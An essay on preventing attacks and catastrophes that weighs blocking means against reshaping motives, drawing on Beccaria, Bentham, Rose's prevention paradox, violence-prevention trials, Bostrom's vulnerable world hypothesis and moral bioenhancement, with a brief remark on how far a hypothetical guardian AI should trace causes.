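# From blocking harmful acts to reshaping human motives in the prevention of catastrophe

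## The argument that prevention leads back from acts to motives

Police forces, security services, schools and legislators all help prevent attacks, in two broadly different ways. *Means denial* is preventing harm by removing weapons, materials, information or opportunities, whatever people may want. *Motive shaping* is preventing harm by changing the grievances, beliefs or desires that lead people to attack. Most governments do both. The harder question is how far a body responsible for preventing attacks should move from blocking them towards changing what people want, and whether that responsibility gives it any reason to limit the shift.

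There is a fairly simple argument that prevention has no reason to stop at blocking harmful acts. Every attacker has a motive, every motive has causes, and dealing with a cause often takes less effort than dealing repeatedly with its results. So whoever looks for the most efficient prevention will move from stopping the bomb to changing the bomber's beliefs, then the schooling behind those beliefs, and eventually economic and political life.

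### Seven places to stop a bombing

Take an invented case. A man of twenty-six means to carry a bomb into a crowded concert hall on a Saturday night. Working backwards from the door, other people could step in at seven places or so:

1. The door. A guard searches his bag and stops him.
2. The materials. Sellers of certain chemicals must ask for a licence, he has none, and he cannot build the device.
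3. The preparation. Police arrest him weeks earlier under a law that makes preparing an attack a crime in itself.
4. The associates. A security service watches the people he meets and writes to before any of them has prepared anything.
5. His beliefs. A friend, a cleric or a government mentor talks him out of the idea that the killing would be justified.
6. His schooling. Ten years earlier, his teachers give him habits of mind that leave him less open to that idea.
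7. The conditions he grew up in. A government does something about the unemployment, discrimination or political exclusion that fed the grievance.

Each of these is an *intervention point*, a place in the chain from social conditions to attack where someone could act to prevent the attack. Prevention is *downstream* when it acts close to the harmful event and *upstream* when it acts on earlier causes. The guard and the chemical licence are means denial, while the mentor, the school and the jobs programme are motive shaping. Arrest and surveillance are harder to classify. They take away the man's freedom to act without changing what he wants, but the police have to judge what he wants before deciding whether to arrest him, because a sack of fertiliser in a farmer's shed is ordinary unless someone intends to use it in an attack.

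The earlier a preventive measure acts, the more it affects people who were never going to hurt anyone, and the harder it is to tell whom it stopped. The guard at the door deals with one man, who has a bomb. But if the country has 10 million pupils, of whom 1,000 will one day want to do what this man wants to do, a lesson meant to prevent bombings reaches 9,999 children who would never have bombed anything for each one who might have. That need not be an objection, since the lesson may be a good one on other grounds.

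### The efficiency argument in numbers

Let *N* be the number of people who want to carry out an attack in a given year, *m* the chance that any one of them gets the means, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each person makes at most one attempt, then

expected attacks = *N* × *m* × *s*.

If 1,000 motivated people each have a 0.1 chance of getting the means and then a 0.2 chance of success, 100 people make an attempt and 20 attacks succeed. Halving the number of motivated people, the chance of getting the means, or the chance of success reduces the number of successful attacks to 10. So far, an official who cares only about that number has no reason to prefer any of the three, and the choice depends on what each halving would require.

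Changing motives starts to look attractive here, because the guard at the concert hall does not protect the railway station. When blocked attackers switch to another target, method, place or time, security researchers call it *displacement*. To rule this out completely, a government would have to guard everything, every night, for as long as anyone wants to attack. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that enough guards to halve *s* cost 10 million a year, while a schools programme that halves *N* costs 60 million once and its effect lasts twenty years. The guards are cheaper for the first six years, but over twenty years they cost 200 million, and the government still has to keep paying them after that.

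The formula is cruder than it looks, though, partly because the effects of separate halvings cannot be added together. If halving one factor cuts the number of attacks from 20 to 10, halving a second factor prevents only 5 more. A country with tight control of explosives therefore prevents fewer attacks by changing minds than a country with no such control.

Another is that the 1,000 people are not alike. Say 900 of them are half-hearted, with a 0.05 chance of getting the means, and 100 are committed, with a 0.55 chance. The average is still 0.1 and the total is still 20 attacks. Suppose a persuasion programme then turns 500 people away from violence, all of them from the half-hearted group, as one would roughly expect. The number of motivated people halves, but expected attacks fall only to 15, because the people most likely to act are all still motivated. The extreme case is what the philosopher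 Nick Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The factors can also affect each other. If heavy policing halves the chance of success but angers another 250 people into wanting to attack, the result is 12.5 attacks instead of 10. A clumsy programme to change motives could anger just as many people while doing less to prevent attacks.

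### Four premises

Nothing in the multiplication favours motives over locks and guards. To get from it to the conclusion that prevention should move upstream, and should go on moving, one has to add four premises:

1. Those who set out to change other people's motives can predict the result.
2. Changing motives costs less than blocking attacks.
3. Only harm and cost count in the choice between measures.
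4. Every cause has a further cause, and nothing in the aim of preventing attacks marks a place to stop.

The argument assumes that motives can be changed predictably and cheaply. This is an empirical claim, and the argument fails if either part is false. The argument also assumes that only harm and cost matter, which is a moral claim. Followers of John Stuart Mill, who think power should rarely be used to interfere with an adult's own choices, will want to reject that claim whatever the harms and costs turn out to be.

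The last premise extends the case for one programme into a case for moving upstream indefinitely. If it is true, a *stopping point*, meaning a principled limit on how far upstream prevention may move, has to come from something other than the goal of prevention. An endless chain of causes does not oblige anyone to act on every link. A government that cares only about efficiency will stop once the next step back costs more than it saves, which may happen quite early, since effects usually get weaker and less certain with distance. But this limit shifts when costs change. If persuasion gets cheaper, the efficient place to act moves further upstream without anyone changing their mind.

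### Beccaria and Bentham

The idea is at least as old as modern criminal law. In 1764 Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese writer on law, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* that it is better to prevent crimes than to punish them. He then listed ways to do this: clear and simple laws, the spread of knowledge, magistrates with an interest in upholding the law, rewards for virtue and, last, education. He thought education was the surest means and the most difficult, but he did not pursue it because he considered the subject too vast for his book and too closely tied to the nature of government.

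Beccaria opposed means denial. He thought that laws against carrying arms disarm only people who had no thought of crime, and that a state that tried to forbid everything that might tempt someone to an offence would have to take away the use of the senses. He had therefore arrived at something like the full upstream argument, but he doubted that the people in charge could produce the motives they wanted by ordering them. Commands, in his view, get only a feigned and passing obedience, and a teacher who wants real virtue has to reach it through the pupil's feelings. His maxim was later put to a more downstream use than he might have liked. According to *Bentham and the Philosophical Nature of Preventive Policing*, it became a central element of Sir Robert Peel's Metropolitan Police Act of 1829, which gave London a police force.

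Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, made the idea into a system. The *Works of Jeremy Bentham* include a treatise on penal law with a part on "indirect means of preventing crimes". Bentham thought punishment, the direct means, had an obvious weakness because it comes after the harm, when it has already failed to prevent the crime. In *Bentham's Calculus*, the criminal-law scholar Özel (2025) explains that, in Bentham's scheme, a voluntary act requires the inclination to do it, the knowledge of how to do it and the power to carry it out. A legislator can work on any of the three. In the case of the concert-hall bomber, the chemical licence and the guard limit power, keeping bomb-making instructions out of circulation limits knowledge, and the mentor and the school shape inclination.

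In *Logical Arrangements, or Instruments of Invention and Discovery*, Bentham gave a more general version that applied to achieving any goal, though he had mostly public duties in mind. His conditions were will and power, and he counted knowledge as part of power. He held that each was necessary and that together they were sufficient. This is why the factors in the efficiency argument multiply. If each condition is necessary, reducing any one of them to zero also reduces attacks to zero.

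Bentham had a chance to try the scheme out in 1798 and 1799, when he drafted two bills for Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who wanted a new kind of police for London. One bill would set up a regular police force for the Thames, and the other a central Board of Police. Merchants in the West Indies trade had already paid for a private river force to stop workers from carrying off cargo on the docks. After its first year Colquhoun claimed that it had prevented losses of more than £100,000, but he was asking the government to take over the force at the time, and the figure would have been hard to check. Parliament passed a cut-down version of the Thames bill in 1800 but did not pass the other bill.

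The river police worked close to the criminal act, with some fifty men watching ships and quays. The rest of the plan went further. The proposed board would have licensed dealers in second-hand goods, so that thieves had nowhere to sell. It would also have published a *Police Gazette* and a *Calendar of Delinquency*. *Bentham on Preventive Police* (Quinn 2021) shows that Bentham meant these to circulate facts about crime and also to mould public opinion, and so influence the will, at a time when he and others feared contagion from revolutionary France. Colquhoun traced crime to indigence, by which he meant poverty so deep that a person can no longer live by working, and he wanted the authorities to watch over the line between the merely poor and the indigent. Within a few years, the two men's concern had widened from stolen cargo to the opinions and habits of London's lower classes.

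Özel is more critical of the episode. Some of what the merchants called theft was a custom among dockworkers, who took sweepings and scrapings from the cargo and regarded them as an addition to their low wages. The new police turned this custom into a crime. On this reading, the system protected property and pushed people into wage labour as much as it prevented harm. Even if this reading is too sweeping, it raises a problem for anyone who wants to count only harm and cost, since somebody must first decide what counts as a harm.

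Özel also argues that Bentham's many complaints about coercion were economic. On this reading, he thought coercion expensive but was ready to use it wherever security seemed to need it. Bentham gives this some support when he writes that whatever government does by its powers is "so much certain evil done, that good may come". This treats coercion as a serious harm to be weighed against its benefits, but does not exempt any part of a person's mind from that calculation.

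### Why the search for causes has no natural end

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who specialized in the safety of industrial systems, examined the claim that every cause has a further cause. In a 1990 paper, he asked what investigators are doing when they find "the cause" of an accident. Suppose that a plant operator opens the wrong valve because two labels look alike. The labels look alike because a designer was in a hurry, the designer was in a hurry because a manager had cut the schedule, and the manager had cut it because a competitor was ahead. Each answer is true, and we can ask why again after each one. Nothing in the events makes one of these the real cause and the others background.

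In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen argues that identifying the causes of an accident in a complex system depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Investigators stop tracing causes when they run out of information, when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. The cause they identify depends a good deal on who is investigating. A designer tends to find a fault in the design, and a judge tends to find a person at fault.

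The bombing works the same way. A detective who traces its causes will probably stop at the seller of the chemicals, a teacher will probably stop at the school, and an economist will probably stop at the closed factory in the bomber's home town. None of them has made a mistake, but their stop rules reflect what they know and which tools they have, and give no principled reason to end the search there.

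An accident investigator works backwards from one event and, with hindsight, picks out a single path that led to it. Someone trying to prevent the next event has to look forwards from the closed factory, where thousands of paths begin and nearly all lead to people who never hurt anybody. The closure can therefore be a true explanation of why one man did what he did and still be a poor place to intervene.

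People now ask the question about a *guardian AI*, a hypothetical, very capable AI whose task would be to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone. They ask because such a system might trace causes much further back than any police force can and know a remedy for most of what it found. Human officials usually stop because they lack knowledge or money. Those limits would do little to constrain a system with these abilities, so its designers would have to set another limit.

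## The public-health case for acting on causes

People who work in public health have made the fullest case for acting on causes, or going "upstream", and the term comes from them. The medical sociologist John McKinlay introduced it with a story a friend had told him about a physician standing by a fast river. The physician hears a drowning man cry out, jumps in, pulls him to shore and gets him breathing, and just then hears another cry. This keeps happening until he is so busy rescuing people that he has no time to see "who the hell is upstream pushing them all in".

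McKinlay (1975), in *A Case For Refocusing Upstream*, focused on "manufacturers of illness", companies and interest groups whose ordinary business makes people sick. His main example was the American food industry. He described three stages: companies promote unhealthy products, people pick up unhealthy habits, and disease follows. Doctors work at the last stage. Most preventive medicine works at the middle one, by urging people to eat less or stop smoking. McKinlay considered this largely downstream too, and thought it blamed people for habits that companies had encouraged.

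McKinlay wanted laws instead. He proposed, for example, that a company spending $1 million on cigarette advertising should have to pay $3 million towards health. For him, going upstream meant shifting attention from the individual to whoever profits from the harm. With the concert-hall bomber, he would have skipped the mentor and the school and addressed the conditions the man grew up in. He was not entirely consistent, since he also wanted a government-backed campaign to tell the public what the manufacturers were doing, which is an attempt to change minds.

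The story is persuasive partly because somebody is doing the pushing. That fits cigarettes quite well, but it fits unemployment or a closed factory less well, because there may be nobody to restrain.

### Rose's prevention paradox

In papers published in 1981 and 1985, Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, separated two questions that doctors tend to treat as one: why one person gets a disease when another does not, and why a whole population has so much of it. The answers can differ. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, any study comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because susceptibility would be the only difference between them.

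He illustrated the consequences for prevention with figures on Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. Applied to 100,000 births, his rates give roughly these numbers:

| Mother's age | Births | Risk per 1,000 births | Babies with the syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78,000 | 0.7 | 55 |
| 30–34 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 35–39 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 40–44 | 950 | 13.1 | 12 |
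| 45 and over | 50 | 34.6 | 2 |

Mothers aged 40 and over are about twenty times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but the younger group has 78 times as many births. Younger mothers therefore have about half of all babies with the syndrome, and the older ones only 13 per cent. More generally, a low-risk group produces more cases than a high-risk group whenever it is larger by a greater factor than its risk is lower. Knowing where the cases occur doesn't mean anyone can prevent them, and Rose had no way to prevent those among the younger mothers.

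He then distinguished two strategies. The *high-risk strategy* is to find the people most likely to fall ill and protect them. Its main advantage is that the advice fits the person, which gives them a reason to listen. Rose had screened some 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers at special risk, and offered counselling to a random half of them. He reported excellent results and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop. Doctors are also more comfortable intervening when a particular patient needs help, they can spend their limited time where it does most good, and any side effects are easier to justify.

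Screening for people at high risk is expensive, and it has to continue indefinitely because each generation has its own susceptible people. Those it identifies have to live differently from their friends, which few manage for long. Screening is also poor at predicting who will become ill. In one British heart study, 2 per cent of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Only 22 per cent of these men had a heart attack over five years, and they accounted for only 12 per cent of all the heart attacks in the study.

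The *population strategy* is to lower everyone's risk a little. Rose calculated that reducing blood pressure by 10 mm Hg across a whole population would prevent about 30 per cent of the deaths attributable to it. If a healthier habit becomes normal, nobody has to keep persuading individuals to adopt it. But a measure that does a great deal for a population may do almost nothing for any given member, because most people were going to be all right anyway. Rose called this the *prevention paradox*. People therefore have little motive to cooperate.

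A small gain is also easily outweighed by a small harm. In Rose's example, a cholesterol-lowering drug tested in a World Health Organization trial seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. He concluded that removing something abnormal, such as polluted air, is probably safe, but that those who propose adding something new, such as a drug, should first produce good evidence that it does no harm. A school lesson meant to prevent bombings would be an addition, and any small chance of its backfiring would apply to every pupil in the country.

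### Does violence have the same shape?

The argument applies to violence if most attackers come from the large group of people who look harmless. The country in the earlier example has 10 million pupils, of whom 1,000 will one day want to carry out an attack. Suppose teachers flag 1 per cent of pupils as worrying, and these pupils are twenty times as likely as the rest to become attackers. About 830 of the 1,000 will still come from the 99 per cent whom nobody flagged. To reach them, a government has to do something that affects everyone.

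Ordinary violent crime is more concentrated than this. In 2014 Örjan Falk and colleagues reported on about 2.4 million people in Sweden. One per cent of them, each with three or more convictions for violence, accounted for 63 per cent of all convictions for violent crime. This looks like an argument for the high-risk strategy, and close to the harmful act it probably is one, since the courts know these people well by their third conviction. Nobody could have listed them when they were six, though, and a programme for six-year-olds has to choose its children at that age. So the further upstream prevention goes, the stronger Rose's reason for including everyone becomes. (Terrorism is much rarer, which makes prediction harder still.)

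### Fundamental causes

Rose hoped that researchers would find the causes of a disease and remove them. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan doubted that this would be enough to break the connection between poverty and ill health. Their 1995 paper, *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, begins with a failed prediction by another sociologist, Charles Kadushin. In 1964 Kadushin reasoned that poor Americans had been sicker than rich ones because of conditions such as bad sanitation and a lack of immunization. Public health programmes had largely dealt with these, so he concluded that the difference had disappeared.

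Later studies found that the health gap between rich and poor was as large as ever or growing. Smoking, diet and exercise had replaced sewage and infection as the risks behind it. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. The difference appeared as the dangers became known, because better-off people were less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit.

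Link and Phelan argue that money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections help protect people against nearly any threat to health, including threats that nobody has discovered yet. They call a social condition that works this way a *fundamental cause*, meaning that its effect on health persists even when someone blocks the particular routes by which it operates. They add that the effect persists only where diseases, knowledge and treatments keep changing. If these stayed the same, blocking the routes one by one would eventually close the health gap between people with more resources and people with fewer. They therefore argue that a government that wants to close the gap has to reduce the inequality in resources, for example through the minimum wage or housing for homeless people.

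This is hard to test directly because few societies equalize resources, but monasteries come close. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) compared two ranks among 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. The padres had degrees and often held the leading positions, while the brothers worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Both ranks had the same housing, similar food and equal access to doctors. In the general population, social status typically makes a difference of five to ten years in life expectancy. Among the monks, there was no statistically significant difference in survival between the ranks in any of six birth cohorts.

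This is good evidence for the theory but not decisive. The oldest cohort had only 58 monks and the youngest only 18 deaths, so a real difference in either group could have gone undetected. A monastery also regulates when its members sleep, work and study, and the monks watch each other's behaviour. We cannot tell how much of the benefit came from equal living conditions and how much from this shared way of life, which matters to anyone who wants to provide equal conditions without imposing the way of life.

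Fundamental causes closely resemble displacement, except that nobody has to choose the new route. The theory is hard to apply to attacks, however, because it concerns the health gap between rich and poor, which can persist while everyone gets healthier. Link and Phelan accept that dealing with particular risks improves public health. An official who wants fewer attacks in total, whatever the social class of the remaining attackers, cannot conclude from their theory that blocking routes is futile.

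### Trials of violence prevention

Some upstream programmes have reduced ordinary violence in randomized trials. One of the best known is Becoming a Man, a course for teenage boys at schools in poor and violent parts of Chicago. It uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Nearly all the boys try force, and the leader then asks why they didn't ask for it.

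Sara Heller and colleagues reported in 2017 on two trials of the course, with about 4,800 boys in total. Taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent while the programme was running. In the first trial, the reduction in arrests did not last beyond the programme year.

A trial in Liberia had longer-lasting results. Christopher Blattman and colleagues randomly assigned 999 men in Monrovia, many of whom lived by street crime, to eight weeks of therapy, a $200 grant, both, or neither. Ten years later, the researchers found most of the men again. Those who had received both were still committing roughly half as much crime and violence as those who had received neither. The effect was largest among the men who began at the highest risk.

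These courses shape motives mildly, by changing how people think. The Chicago course makes a boy less likely to fight without thinking, but he may still decide, on reflection, that he has to. Both trials also recruited people from dangerous places or ways of life, so they are evidence for something closer to Rose's high-risk strategy than to a programme for everyone.

Results from early childhood programmes are less consistent. In the 1960s researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, assigned 123 poor children either to the Perry Preschool or to no preschool. By the age of 40, 32 per cent of the preschool group had been arrested at least once for a violent crime, compared with 48 per cent of the others. The difference is large, but the study was very small. In 2022 another team published results for 2,990 children who had applied to Tennessee's state preschool programme, where a lottery decided who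 got in. By sixth grade, at about age twelve, the children who had won places had lower test scores and more disciplinary trouble than those who had not. The two programmes differed in many ways, and trouble at school is not the same as violence. Still, the efficiency argument assumes that people who try to shape motives can predict the result, and in Tennessee the effects were the opposite of those predicted.

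### Changing conditions and changing minds

Petr Skrabanek, a doctor who settled in Ireland after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, thought the population strategy would end in coercion. In *The Death of Humane Medicine and the Rise of Coercive Healthism* (1994), he attacked Rose by name for suggesting that the whole of society needed re-education in its "perception of what is normal". In outline, he expected health educators to start by giving people the facts. When some people listened and carried on as before, the educators would regard this as a failure instead of a choice, and would turn to advertising techniques, then financial penalties, and then the law. His examples included a plan in Singapore to grade schoolchildren's weight in their report books and a proposal to give driving licences only to people who had undergone health screening.

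Skrabanek used the word "coercion" very loosely. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* defines it more carefully, as a credible threat meant to stop someone from doing something. By this definition, a fine for cycling without a helmet is coercive, but a leaflet about cholesterol is not. Skrabanek's comparisons with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union do not help his case either. But the mechanism he described is plausible, and one can believe in it without sharing his politics. McKinlay, who was attacking corporations, had already asked whether health workers were using health to abolish behaviour that the middle classes disapproved of.

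The obvious reply is that governments can often change the conditions people live in without trying to change their minds. Skrabanek himself accepted clean water, vaccination and slaughterhouse inspection as proper preventive medicine. Link and Phelan give the example of contaminated meat. Health officials can tell everyone to cook chicken thoroughly and scrub the chopping board, but safety then depends on millions of people changing their habits. If the government instead employs enough inspectors to keep contaminated chicken out of the shops, it doesn't have to persuade cooks to change.

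*Changing conditions* here means altering people's circumstances, such as their water, housing or wages. *Changing minds* means trying to alter their beliefs, desires or habits of thought directly. The first seems much less intrusive, but people often cannot opt out of it. The public water supply, for example, is harder to avoid than a leaflet. Critics of Rose object that his strategy imposes measures on people who never agreed to them. *Kindness as a public health action* answers that the benefit sometimes outweighs the lack of consent, as with seat belts. Skrabanek would not have accepted this, since he objected even to a law requiring fences around domestic swimming pools.

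Violence poses a further difficulty. Clean water prevents cholera whatever the drinker believes, but a better wage prevents a bombing only if it removes the earner's desire to bomb anyone, or weakens it enough that he doesn't act. Changing conditions can therefore be a way of shaping motives. It differs from mentoring or teaching in that nobody tells the man what to conclude from his new circumstances.

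There is some evidence that this can be enough. In a trial that Heller published in 2014, 1,634 pupils from violent Chicago neighbourhoods applied for summer jobs, and a lottery decided who received an offer. Over the next sixteen months, those offered jobs had 43 per cent fewer arrests for violent crime than the others, or about four fewer per 100 people. Some spent part of the paid week in classes on managing their thoughts and emotions, but they did about as well as those who only worked. The jobs also came with adult mentors, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the wage. Heller reported in 2022 that later trials in Chicago and Philadelphia had also reduced young people's involvement with the criminal justice system.

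Researchers in Philadelphia intervened even less directly on people, by cleaning up derelict vacant lots. In a trial published in 2018, Charles Branas and colleagues randomly assigned 541 lots to a full clean-up with grass and trees, a simpler clean-up, or nothing. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence around the treated lots fell by 29 per cent. The reason is unclear. Neighbours used the outdoor spaces more, which may have changed how people behaved there, but overgrown lots are also a convenient place to hide a gun, so part of the effect may have been means denial.

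Skrabanek also had a reservation about improving living conditions for the sake of prevention. He thought people were entitled to decent conditions as a matter of fairness, and that longer lives would be a welcome by-product. Jobs and housing could likewise be provided as a matter of fairness, with less violence as a by-product. A government that pays for them only to prevent attacks has a reason to concentrate them where it expects attackers to come from, and to stop paying when a trial shows no effect.

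## Changing motives when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe

Halving violence, as the Monrovia programme roughly did, is a great success against ordinary crime, because the harm is more or less proportional to the number of people who commit it. But if one person could kill a hundred million, a programme that persuaded half the people who wanted to do this not to would leave the other half, any one of whom could still cause the catastrophe.

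In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how a civilization could protect itself against a technology like that. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it took only glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but sooner or later someone would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. He thinks that some people among billions would always be willing to use such a bomb, out of hatred, revenge or delusion,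 for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

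Bostrom lists four ways to achieve safety: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects only limited help from restricting technology. A complete halt would mean stopping inventive work nearly everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more realistic, but it may only delay the danger.

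### Where changing preferences would help

Bostrom's name for changing the range of motives is *preference modification*, and he thinks its value depends on who holds the destructive power.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, anyone might have one. Devastating civilization with them might take an attacker in each of several hundred cities, still a tiny share of the world's population, while a sufficiently lethal virus might require only one attacker. In the virus case, preference modification would have to leave nobody willing to attack, and reducing the number to ten would not be enough. Bostrom considers this unpromising "in the absence of extremely effective means", so a large advance in AI persuasion could weaken his objection.

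He makes an exception for the first few years after a discovery, when only people with specialist training and equipment can use it. Closer screening of applicants to certain biology laboratories could then reduce the risk noticeably. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already vet their staff, but there is no global system, so an attacker can apply to a laxer laboratory abroad. The rules also protect samples of microorganisms better than they protect information. Screening changes the range of motives inside the laboratory by keeping some people out, not by changing anyone's mind, so it is a form of means denial that uses motive as the test for access.

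Preference modification looks more promising when only a few states have the power to cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, whichever nuclear power attacks first survives more or less unharmed, so each has reason to strike before the other does. The danger would be much smaller if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. This would be hard to achieve, but changing the attitudes of a few governments is easier than changing those of nearly everyone in the residual.

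In the last case, ordinary gain tempts millions of people, as in a much worse version of global warming. Suppose some action saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their yearly income, and civilization collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. Even a remarkably successful moral campaign that raised the necessary temptation from 1 to 2 per cent would save civilization only if *X* fell between those two figures. His guess fits how little most people give to charity, though he admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

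Bostrom also describes catastrophes that nobody intends, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Removing people's wish to destroy would not prevent them.

### Why halving the residual achieves so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that we have little idea how destructive such a technology would be, so we should treat each order of magnitude as about equally likely. He does not show the calculation, so what follows is a reconstruction.

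Let *R* be the number of people in the residual and *K* the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization, which nobody knows in advance. Devastation follows if *K* is no larger than *R*. Let *k* be the smallest value that *K* could have. If *K* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The chance that *K* is no larger than *R* is then proportional to log(*R*/*k*). Halving *R* subtracts log 2, so

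relative cut in risk = log 2 / log(*R*/*k*).

| *R*/*k* | Cut in risk from halving the residual | Share of the residual to remove in order to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 8,000 | 8% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 99.9% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If a single attacker might be enough, halving that number cuts the risk by only 8 per cent, because it helps only if a catastrophe would take between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. If it would take fewer, the remaining 4,000 could still cause one.

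The result depends on the assumption about *K*. Someone with good reason to think devastation would take thousands of attackers should expect more from changing motives. The reconstruction also counts everyone in the residual as a successful attacker, which is too pessimistic if locks and police stop most of them.

Suppose that in the invented country from earlier, with 1,000 would-be bombers and 20 successful attacks expected in a year, a single success would now be a catastrophe, and that the attempts are independent. A catastrophe is then practically certain. Halving the number of would-be bombers reduces the expected successes to 10, but the chance of at least one is still above 99.99 per cent. If other measures had already reduced the expected number to 1, the same halving would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 39 per cent. Persuasion therefore achieves almost nothing against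 a weapon of this kind until other measures have made success rare, whereas with ordinary bombs, tight control of explosives left fewer successful attacks for persuasion to prevent.

This arithmetic also applies to measures that don't target motives. Halving the number of people who can get the materials would have the same small effect. Bostrom therefore looks for an almost completely reliable measure, and he doubts that preference modification could be one without "radically re-engineering human nature on a fully global scale".

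### Watching everyone

Bostrom looks for that reliability in preventive policing. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

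Such a system leaves people's desires alone and acts when they start to prepare an attack. It also has to cover the whole world, because someone could release the virus in a state that declined to take part. This is why Bostrom thinks some dangers require global governance as well as policing.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want much stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not recommend the system outright. He leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers, which include helping despots to survive and helping intolerant majorities to impose their views. Waiting until the threat is visible may not be an option. If a blogger could work out how to turn last week's laboratory result into a weapon, there might be only hours of warning. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom accepts that this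 would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects that there are other solutions. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic acts and leave other freedoms intact. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple seems to have done little harm to individuals, although it knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen. But Apple cannot arrest anyone, which weakens the comparison. Nielsen leaves the design of such a system for later work.

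### Changing everyone

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started from much the same problem as Bostrom but drew the conclusion he avoids. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020) traces their position to a 2008 paper on "ultimate harm", their term for humanity's destruction of itself. They argued that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity were willing to cause it, that would be enough people. They proposed *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical methods to make people more moral. Because those who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer, Persson and Savulescu thought that a safe and effective version should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water". Their later defence, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011), added that moral education alone is probably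 not enough to prevent the destruction of life on Earth.

Their later work moves away from compulsion, which Gibson argues may be unnecessary. If immoral behaviour spreads from person to person, enough volunteers for the treatment could stop the spread and protect even untreated people, as vaccination produces herd immunity. This might well reduce everyday violence. But herd immunity prevents outbreaks while still allowing isolated cases, and one person with a sufficiently lethal weapon is enough to cause a catastrophe.

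Savulescu and Persson published a thought experiment in 2012 that has no such gap, and *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it again. The "God Machine" is a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can justify it. They doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. They use it to examine whether the horror most people feel at the idea has a rational basis, given that those same people approve when police stop a terrorist attack in advance.

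In the case of the concert-hall bomber, the machine would act after all the upstream measures had failed. It would leave his schooling, his friends and his grievance as they were and remove only the decision to kill. It is about as far downstream as a measure can be while still acting on the mind, but it is far more intrusive than a school lesson. A limit only on how far upstream prevention may go would therefore permit the machine.

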